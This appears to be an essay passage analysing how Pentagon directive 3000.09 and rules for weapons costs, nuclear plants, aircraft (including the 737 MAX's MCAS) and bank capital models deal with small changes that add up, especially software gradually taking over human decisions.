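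Before development, senior reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for input. They accept plans at that stage, but before fielding they want demonstrations. For instance, engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This monitoring requirement is valuable because the medical device rules mostly miss changes in use.

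AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a plain-text copy of the directive, lists four kinds of weapon that skip the review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, from sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles;
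3. operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at objects;
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

### Changes to an approved weapon

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the approval no longer covers it. The baseline is fixed, as it is when the FDA compares a device with the last cleared one, so ten small changes should count together.

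How many changes the rule sends back for review depends on how broadly officials wrote the original approval. If they approved a weapon to attack radar stations in open desert, using it against radars in a city would plainly need a new review. If they approved it for "enemy air defences" and named no terrain, the same change might not. A service that expects to keep modifying a weapon therefore has a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start, and the directive sets no limit on how broad one can be.

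The list of changes also leaves out staffing. At the first review, officials consider how the armed forces plan to use the weapon, which presumably includes how many weapons each operator will supervise. If a unit later goes from one operator per weapon to one for every twenty, that may not change any of the five items on the list. Monitoring should detect the change, but the directive doesn't require a new review when it does.

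The directive clearly provides for retraining, since it requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. But it doesn't specify whether a model with the same code and different training data counts as a substantially different algorithm. An engineer could reasonably argue that the algorithm is unchanged, even if the retrained model makes different mistakes, as the replacement triage model did while still being right in 95% of cases.

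Treating every retraining as a new weapon wouldn't work either, because a model that engineers retrain monthly would need 24 senior reviews a year. Something like the FDA's predetermined change control plan would probably work better. The directive has no formal equivalent, although officials could presumably write similar limits into the scope of an approval.

### A drone that never needs the review

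A weapon that has never had a senior review needs one only when a modification takes it outside the exemptions. That leaves a lot of room. Take an invented drone that carries four missiles. At first its operator watches the video, finds a vehicle and guides each missile to it by laser, and the directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides manually. Over several years, the drone gets six software releases:

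| Release | What the software takes over | Term in the directive's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steering the missile to the vehicle that the operator marks | Terminal guidance |
| 2 | Following every vehicle in view | Tracking |
| 3 | Labelling vehicles by type and likely side | Identifying potential targets |
| 4 | Alerting the operator to likely targets, so that she no longer watches the video | Cueing |
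| 5 | Putting the targets she has approved in order | Prioritising selected targets |
| 6 | Choosing the moment to fire at each one | Timing of when to fire |

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows all six functions, provided the operator still decides which targets to select. It mentions prioritising only for targets the operator has already selected. But the list is open-ended, so software that cues the most important vehicles first would probably qualify too.

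After the sixth release, the operator receives an alert and either approves it or doesn't, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The software has determined which vehicles she considers and what she believes they are, and it will decide when to fire. If her unit assigns her twelve drones and each raises an alert every two minutes, she has ten seconds per alert. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she now has little chance of informing herself, and most of the real authority has passed to the software. She still formally selects every target, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous and has never needed a senior review.

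The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". So software may identify *potential* targets without selecting them, and the difference can be a single tap on a screen.

A tap can also cover more than one target. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group, while a type of tank is too general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Software that searches that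 area and identifies which tanks belonged to the original group does much of the target selection.

A seventh release might let the drone attack a vehicle of its own choice when it loses its radio link. That would make a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, and the directive clearly requires both reviews for such a change. The officials would then examine the whole drone, including everything the first six releases added. But if the last human step stays, however little it amounts to in practice, the accumulated changes may never get a review. American law makes the Pentagon measure a weapons programme's cost growth against an original estimate, but the directive doesn't require a similar running total of the tasks a weapon's software has taken over.

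The word "intended" weakens the line further, because a weapon may be able to do more than its users intend. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The drones are semi-autonomous because of how people choose to run them, so making such a weapon fully autonomous may take little more than a change of setting.

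### Checks short of a review

The directive guards against that last change by requiring specific approval before commanders use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. Because the rule covers use as well as modification, it would apply to a unit that switched on an autonomous mode during a battle. It would also require approval to turn a ship's missile defence system into one that hunts for targets ashore. But it does not cover the drone's first six releases, which all stay within the exemption.

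The directive makes the under secretary for acquisition responsible for ensuring that purchasing guidance requires a written determination when a weapon is exempt. Officials should make this determination before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review also covers modifications, so a careful service might produce a determination for each of the drone's six releases. Each would correctly state that the drone is semi-autonomous. The determinations would be more useful if they also recorded what the software did at each stage, which would make them a kind of authority register, but the directive doesn't require that. A service that is unsure whether a weapon needs review can ask a working group of Pentagon officials, but it doesn't have to.

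The testing rules come closest to detecting the transfer. They apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and they cover changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Testers must look for new "operating states", the conditions a system can be in. The drone might have three: searching, waiting for the operator, and firing. A state transition matrix records which state can follow which. At first, the drone can reach the firing state only from the waiting state, and it goes back to waiting after each shot. Once it can work through a list of approved targets, it can go straight from one shot to the next. The matrix then has a new entry that shows where a human step has disappeared.

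Each new state can require extra tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides whether they are needed. A change to the matrix is a better indicator of a shift in authority than anything in the rules for chemical plants or medical devices, because the matrix covers the sequence of human and machine steps. But such a change leads to more testing, which establishes whether the drone works safely, not whether the operator should have lost a decision. The matrix also wouldn't change if the software got better at labelling vehicles and the operator stopped checking the labels.

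Monitoring has a similar limit. The services must watch all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for changes in design or operating environment that call for more tests. But they must monitor changes in *use* only as a condition of fielding a weapon that goes through senior review. That requirement therefore doesn't cover the semi-autonomous drone whose operator now has ten seconds per alert, even though monitoring its use would be the most likely way to detect that change.

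### Targeting software outside the directive

The drone's makers could remove its labelling and cueing functions and run them on a computer at headquarters. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, or to unarmed platforms such as reconnaissance drones. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who passes them to a pilot, would therefore be exempt from both the testing rules and the review. The directive also excludes cyber tools because, Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023), other policies govern them.

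Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people would have shared the work and may have planned some of the strikes long before. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The report doesn't establish that AI picked the school, but an officer with time to check might catch an outdated label.

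*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting such software as a weapon in its own right if it can select and attack targets without an operator. This would arguably just apply the directive's existing definition consistently, since that definition describes what a system does rather than what it is made of. But the change would close only part of the gap. Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve would become semi-autonomous under the wider definition, so it would have to go through testing but would still be exempt from senior review.

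Britain's policy on dependable AI, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 from 2024, is broader because it covers AI across defence rather than only in weapons, so it includes targeting software. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The Red Cross's guide to these legal reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that changes their function. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews of modified weapons, including semi-autonomous ones. So a lawyer may well review the hypothetical drone several times. But the lawyer's job is to decide whether the drone is lawful, and a drone can be lawful even if it automates most of the operator's thinking.

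### Waivers, and the missing count

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct the reviews. The weapon must still meet the testing requirements and comply with the law of war. But the directive sets no expiry date for waivers and doesn't require a review once the emergency is over. A weapon fielded under a waiver could easily become permanent once troops rely on it, as a temporary change at a chemical plant can.

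Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous when it revised the directive. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. Its main improvement was that the flow chart and the working group turned a vague process into one officials could follow.

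There is no public count of reviews or waivers. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. This makes it hard to check an older claim that no weapon had needed the review by 2019. If true, the claim could mean that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or that programmes had stayed just inside them. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement denying it.

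A count of the written determinations would help distinguish these explanations. For example, if the Pentagon had recorded 200 exemptions and no reviews, and many of the exempt weapons had since gained new functions, the exemption would be the main reason for the lack of reviews.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The Trump administration wants AI in military service much faster. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He also ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. If suppliers can't set their own limits, more depends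 on the Pentagon's internal rules.

On 5 June, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires an annual review afterwards. The memorandum says earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight. It presents AI as a way to protect American troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. It still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, requires the armed forces to test them, and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use.

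The military argument for going faster is serious. A drone that needs a person's approval before it attacks is of little use once an enemy jams its radio link. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that attacking with one small drone can take three to six people. An army that wants to use thousands at once can't staff them that way. Uncrewed weapons also keep people out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft.

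It is less clear that senior review holds the United States back. CSIS mostly blames fragmented software and a habit of starting with grand concepts instead of soldiers' needs. It also describes Russia's lead inconsistently, saying in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The experiments CSIS recommends starting in exercises wouldn't need the second review, because the directive doesn't count exercises or experiments as fielding.

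The annual review covers the policy and doesn't require anyone to reassess a weapon. It may still be useful. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and the previous gap between revisions was more than ten years. But officials might adjust the rules each year to fit what weapons have come to do, making the policy itself a moving baseline. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, partly because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

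One part of the memorandum would directly help with creeping automation. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Hospitals generally have no such protection against remote updates. The requirement would give the Pentagon a chance to examine each important release, although someone would still have to ask how the release affects the operator's role.

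A week after the president signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops, including attacks based on recommendations from decision-support software. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents to turn host countries against American bases, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on preventing civilian harm. Most of the questions concern what happens when a weapon fails, and none is about which modifications would need a new review.

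The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no rewritten directive appears to be public, so it's unclear whether the treatment of modifications has changed. The Pentagon may have finished the work without publishing it, since the memorandum requires it only to issue an update. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field many more drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned command for autonomous warfare is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers to the command.

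### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. According to Liang, the bill would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. For the invented drone, an institution could use such records to see how often the operator rejects an alert and, if they included times, how long she takes, which is most of what it needs to start measuring real authority.

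The bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would make it harder to miss a trend, which the Nimrod's engineers did, but it wouldn't detect a transfer of authority that had caused no incidents. Another provision, from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the retention of essential fighting skills. This matters for the operator because her ability to reject a bad alert depends on having once found targets herself.

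The law's effect would depend largely on whether it copied the exemptions along with the review requirement. If it did, the drone could still gain all six functions without a review, and changing that would take an act of Congress. Enforcement is also in doubt because the bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's office of operational testing, and the administration has proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

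The version of the House bill that the chamber's armed services committee approved in June tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the bill that the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate committee's version. The two chambers hadn't agreed on a final text by then, so any of the Senate provisions could still change or disappear.

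## Which existing rules count small changes together?

The law requires the Pentagon to keep a running total of what a weapon costs, but it keeps no such total of the tasks the weapon's software has taken over. Rules for nuclear plants, aircraft and banks' capital models also address small changes that add up, each in a different way. All four sets of rules have been applied for years to quantities that are easier to measure than decision authority.

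### Weapons costs: two baselines at once

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy law in 1982, after several American weapons programmes, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, ran far over budget in the early 1980s. Representative David McCurdy, who sponsored the law with Senator Sam Nunn, expected the threat of bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price.

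The law tracks unit cost, which is roughly a programme's total cost divided by the number of weapons it buys. A large enough rise is a breach, and the U.S. Code's *Cost Growth—Unit Cost Reports (Nunn-McCurdy)* sets two levels of breach against two baselines:

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

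The original baseline is normally the estimate made before the weapon entered development. The current baseline is the latest revision. Revisions are routine, because section 4214 of the same title requires one baseline before development, another before production and a third before full-rate production. A programme can therefore revise its baseline twice just by following the law.

Suppose the first estimate for an aircraft is $100 million, and the Pentagon sets a new baseline after each of the first two cost rises:

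| Unit cost | Current baseline | Rise over current | Rise over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $114 million | $100 million | 14% | 14% |
| $131 million | $114 million | 14.9% | 31%: significant breach |
| $150 million | $131 million | 14.5% | 50%: critical breach |

If cost increases are measured only against the current baseline, the aircraft's cost rises by 50 percent without a breach. Congress closed that gap in January 2006 by requiring comparison with the original baseline as well. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors, explains that the Pentagon could previously avoid a breach by revising its estimate. The cost reports for 2005 were the first to use the new test, and 13 of the 17 breaches in them were against the original baseline.

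Congress made an exception for programmes that were already more than 50% over their original estimates on the day the amendment took effect. Their current baselines became their official original baselines. Reports still had to show the first estimate, though it no longer triggered anything. A hospital that adopted a fixed baseline today would also have to decide whether to count automation it had already accepted.

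The current baseline is still useful because it catches sudden jumps. If a programme has rebaselined from $100 million to $110 million and its cost then rises to $127 million, the 27% rise over the original baseline is not a breach, but the rise over the current baseline is, because it exceeds 15%.

The Pentagon can reset the original baseline only after a critical breach. In the example, $150 million could then become the new original baseline, and the next critical breach of that baseline would come at $225 million. The hypothetical hospital's fixed baseline works the same way.

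### What a critical breach sets off

After a significant breach, the Pentagon has to notify Congress and send it a detailed cost report. After a critical one, the defence secretary must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing it with reduced requirements, and of the alternatives. The secretary must then terminate the programme unless he certifies in writing that

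1. it is essential to national security;
2. no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably;
3. the Pentagon's cost-assessment office finds the new estimates reasonable;
4. it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
5. its managers can control the cost.

A programme that survives loses its most recent milestone approval, which is its permission to be in its current phase of development or production. The Pentagon must restructure the programme and approve the phase again before signing most new contracts. Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009, out of concern that programmes with chronic cost growth never ended.

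Programmes with critical breaches are still seldom cancelled. GAO counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical, and 18 of the programmes breached more than once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. It names three programmes from that period that the Pentagon cancelled after a critical breach: a scout helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a military radio. That is one cancellation for every eight critical breaches, and GAO thought it unclear whether the breach led to the presidential helicopter's cancellation. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, counts four cancellations since 2007, but the fourth that the Congressional Research Service names, a naval missile-defence system, dates from 2001.

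These reviews can be useful even if they rarely lead to cancellation, since a review can improve a programme without ending it. The most prominent recent test is the Sentinel, a planned intercontinental missile. The Pentagon certified it in 2024 although the restructured programme would cost 81% more than planned, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget campaign group, dismissed the certification as box-checking. But the missile also lost its approval for full development. On 5 December 2026, more than two years later, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the Pentagon was close to restoring it. Having to regain approval is a real burden, even for a programme that nobody intends to cancel.

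Breaches have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year over the decade from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year in GAO's period. Few analysts credit the law for the decline, which began while budgets were tight and the Pentagon was starting fewer programmes.

### What the cost figure hides

When the Senate debated the original amendment in 1981, Senator John Tower compared it to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". More than half of the breaches between 2007 and 2015 occurred once a weapon was in production, when it was too late to change most of the design decisions. Certification can take as long as 255 days from the day a manager first suspects a critical breach.

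The choice of unit also produces false alarms and missed alarms. The Pentagon once planned to buy 24,000 of a small guided bomb, then cut the number to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and breached the threshold. Congress later softened the consequences of critical breaches caused mainly by a change in quantity.

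By 2016, the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown more than 20% in cost, but the law measured cost growth across the whole class, which had not breached the limit. A hospital that averaged its automation across every department could similarly miss a large increase in its emergency department.

Managers can also change a programme to keep it under the threshold. A Marine Corps helicopter programme reportedly cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. The law covers only the largest programmes, so overruns can build up on smaller ones without triggering it.

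The House's defence bill for fiscal 2026 would have made the law stricter by cutting the time for reporting a breach to 30 days, counting operating costs and covering components worth more than $500 million. Its sponsors first wanted a second critical breach to end a programme automatically, but dropped that in a compromise. The 30-day limit did not become law, and the U.S. Code's *Unit Cost Reports*, current to September 2026, still allows 45 days. The final act changed less. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, it removed the defence secretary's duty to consult a council of senior officers about a programme's requirements, and kept the presumption of termination.

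The dispute has resumed over the bill for fiscal 2027. POGO asked for faster reporting, the inclusion of operating costs, and a requirement that Congress itself reauthorise a programme after its second critical breach. POGO (2026) found two of these three changes in the version the House passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee's version would leave the law unchanged.

### Nuclear plants: a share of whatever margin remains

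An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and the calculated effects of various accidents. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, a utility may change what the report describes without first obtaining a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. The others cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of calculation.

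A 1999 revision introduced the word "minimal". The earlier wording allowed no increase at all, which on a strict reading would have sent trivial changes to the regulator. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, then set a numerical threshold in its guidance, NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in 2000. An increase in the radiation dose that people would receive in an accident is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the currently calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

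Take an invented plant with a limit of 25 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and a calculated dose of 5 rem. Its margin is 20 rem, so the first change may add 2 rem. That leaves a margin of 18, and the second change may add 1.8. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the remaining margin is

20 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

After ten changes, the remaining margin is 20 × 0.349, or about 7 rem. The calculated dose has risen from 5 rem to 18, and the plant has used 65% of its original margin, though no change counted as more than minimal. If the baseline had stayed at the first assessment, the first change would have used up the allowance.

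This baseline also moves, but it is better than the hospital's because each step is smaller than the last, so the dose can approach the limit without reaching it. The guidance also requires the dose to stay within the NRC's acceptance value for the type of accident, which for some accidents is well below the general limit. The total dose therefore has a fixed cap, even though each step is measured from a new baseline.

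Whether the ceiling is enough depends on what the margin is for. If it exists only to keep people below a known safe dose, using 65% of it does no harm. If it also allows for errors in the calculation, the plant has given up most of that protection without anyone deciding to.

The NRC can at least see small changes adding up, because utilities must send it a summary of the changes they made under the rule at least every two years. A device maker's letters to file, by contrast, stay with the maker unless an inspector asks for them. But neither the NRC nor the utility has to do anything when the changes in those summaries reach a certain total.

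Under NEI 96-07, a utility first screens each proposed change to see whether it needs a full evaluation against the eight criteria. The guidance treats a change as adverse, and therefore in need of evaluation, if it fundamentally alters how a safety-related function is performed or controlled. Its examples include replacing an automatic action with a manual one, "or vice versa". Handing an operator's task to software therefore triggers an evaluation regardless of how well the software performs. None of the FDA's flowchart questions triggers a review simply because software takes over a person's task.

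The protection is limited because the utility does the evaluation itself and may well conclude that it needs no approval. The passage also covers only functions that the safety report describes. And if software recommends an action while the operator still turns the switch, the means of control arguably hasn't changed, even if she always follows the recommendation. A later supplement on digital equipment partly closes that last gap by having utilities consider how new displays and controls affect an operator's ability to notice a problem, understand it, plan a response and carry it out. Those tasks closely match the four functions into which Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation.

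The rule's best-known failure involved replacement steam generators that Southern California Edison installed at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Each had 377 more tubes than the old model and a different internal structure. The company obtained licence amendments for some related technical limits but concluded that the new design didn't need the NRC's approval. In January 2012, less than a year after one reactor restarted, a tube leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors, and neither ran again.

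In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed an opportunity to notice weaknesses in the company's evaluation when it inspected the work in 2009. A fuller review might still have missed the fault, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam that made the tubes vibrate. But an approval process would have required the company to defend the differences between the old and new generators together, before installing the new ones.

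### Aircraft: when an old design must meet new standards

An aircraft maker receives a type certificate for a design that meets the safety standards of the time. It can then develop the design for decades by amending the certificate, which costs far less than certifying a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing is still building versions of it.

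Under the FAA's changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a changed aircraft in principle has to meet the standards in force when the maker applies for the change. It may meet older standards instead if the FAA finds the change not significant, if the change does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold.

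The rule also requires the FAA to consider each change in the context of all previous relevant design changes. In an example from the agency's guidance, a manufacturer proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5% after earlier increases of 10% and 15%, made without updating the standards the aircraft had to meet. The FAA should treat the proposal as an increase of about 30%. The FAA counts changes from when the aircraft last moved to newer standards, so the baseline is fixed, much as it is when the FDA compares a device with the last cleared one.

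Apart from that illustration, the threshold is a matter of judgement. A significant change obliges the maker to bring the affected parts of the aircraft up to date, which is a more definite consequence than a review. That gives the maker a strong reason to argue that a change is minor or that an exception applies.

### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 MAX entered this process in 2012 and triggered the rule. The FAA classed the changes as significant and applied newer standards to much of the aircraft, with exceptions that included some requirements for cockpit alerts. The problem arose within the development programme, where a piece of flight-control software gained power in steps.

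The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down without a command from the pilots. The first version was meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the plane was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

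In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. Boeing removed the g-force condition because high g-forces don't arise in a slow approach to a stall. This left MCAS dependent on a single sensor. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing also raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

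Each step had a sound engineering reason, but together they turned a rarely used aid into a system that could overpower the crew because of one faulty sensor. It did so on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the revision. FAA test pilots knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Indonesia's accident investigators and a committee of the US House of Representatives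 also criticised the assumptions in Boeing's safety analysis. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a false activation within seconds and correct it, and had judged that the larger movement did not make a false activation more dangerous at low speed.

The changed product rule compares a new model with an earlier certified one. But MCAS grew after its first safety assessment and before the FAA certified the MAX, so the useful baseline would have been that first assessment. A requirement to repeat the assessment if stabiliser movement exceeded the assessed 0.6 degrees would have caught the change at once. MCAS's "authority" could be measured in degrees, so the requirement would not have needed an abstract definition of it.

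In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to work towards judging changes in the context of the whole aircraft, as the technical review had recommended. The Act also requires makers of large airliners to disclose details of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or alters its flight path or airspeed. They must update the disclosure if a later design change would materially alter the disclosed details.

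Of the four sets of rules, this disclosure duty comes closest to an authority register. It depends on what the software can do without a person's command, and it applies throughout the software's development. It would not cover a system that only advises the pilots, even if they always followed its advice.

### Banks: numerical thresholds and a ban on splitting

Large banks in the European Union may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A model estimates how risky each loan is, and the bank adds up its loans weighted by that risk. The lower the total, the less capital the bank has to hold, so a bank could use any revision of a model to save money.

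EU Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to these models by their effect. For credit risk, it works as follows:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole group's risk-weighted total by 1.5% or more | Obtain the supervisor's permission |
| Cuts the total for the loans that the model covers by 15% or more | Obtain the supervisor's permission |
| Cuts the total for those loans by 5% or more, but stays below both limits above | Notify the supervisor beforehand |
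| Anything smaller | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

Some kinds of change need permission or advance notice whatever their numerical effect. Only reductions count towards the thresholds, because a change that makes the bank hold more capital doesn't worry the supervisor. The regulation originally also covered models for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, but a reform that took effect in 2025 ended their use for setting capital.

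The bank measures each change by running the old and new versions of the model on the same loans at the same date, so that a different mix of loans isn't mistaken for a change in the model. A hospital could do the same by running last year's triage tool and this year's on one set of patient records.

But that comparison measures each change against the latest version, so the baseline moves. If a model covers a tenth of a bank's risk, ten revisions that each cut the model's total by 4.9% would reduce that total by 39.5%. Each revision would cut the group's total by less than half a per cent, so on the numbers alone the bank would only have to report each one afterwards.

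The regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the more serious category. The temptation to split is real, since officials have divided public contracts to keep each part below a limit. The ban also takes little work to apply, because no one has to measure the combined size of the changes.

A ban on splitting deals with evasion, but it applies only if the parts really belong to one change. A supervisor who finds ten revisions in a single project plan has a good case that they do. If ten teams each improved the model for their own reasons over five years, nobody split a single change, even though the total is the same 39.5%. Creeping automation usually looks like the second case. A fixed baseline deals with such accumulation whether or not anyone intended it.

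It is hard to judge how well the ban works because successful splits are hard to detect. The European Central Bank's review of internal models, which ended in 2021, gives some indirect evidence that ordinary approvals had let problems build up. Its inspectors made more than 5,000 findings at 65 banks, and the resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%. The review shows the value of re-examining a whole model instead of only its latest revision, but because it tested whether the models met the rules, it can't tell us how much of the shortfall came from a series of small changes.

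### The four rules on one emergency department

| Rule | Baseline | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy | Current and original | Cost per weapon | Report to Congress; at the critical level, termination unless the secretary certifies the programme |
| Nuclear plants | Moving, with a fixed ceiling | Increase in risk, including accident dose | Licence amendment before the change |
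| Aircraft | Fixed at the last move to newer standards | Relevant design changes, by judgement | Current standards for the affected parts |
| Bank models | Moving, with a ban on splitting | Fall in the risk-weighted total | Supervisor's permission before the change |

The invented emergency department moved 28% of its decisions to software in seven changes of 4 percentage points each. It could apply each rule's method to these changes in turn.

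Following the Nunn-McCurdy pattern, the hospital might set a threshold of 5 points against the current baseline and 10 points against the original. The first two changes would pass. The third would bring the total to 12 points and trigger a review. If the original baseline then reset, the sixth change would trigger another. The hospital would hold two reviews instead of the three required by a single fixed baseline with a 5-point limit, but it would have more room for routine improvement.

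Under the nuclear pattern, each change could automate up to 10% of the decisions that people still make without triggering a review. Even the last change automates only 5.3% of them, so there would be no review. A fixed ceiling would help only if the hospital had set it below 28%. If a change had to exceed 5 points to trigger a review, the bank pattern would also produce none, because several departments made the changes for separate reasons and nobody split a larger change into smaller ones.

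Under the aircraft pattern, the result would depend on the reviewer, because the method rightly requires her to consider all the relevant changes since the last full assessment but sets no numerical threshold at which she must act. The pattern would also make a significant change more expensive for the hospital, since the affected parts of the department would have to meet today's standards for staffing and supervision instead of those that applied when the hospital bought its first tool.

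## What must buyers and suppliers of AI disclose or reassess when a system changes?

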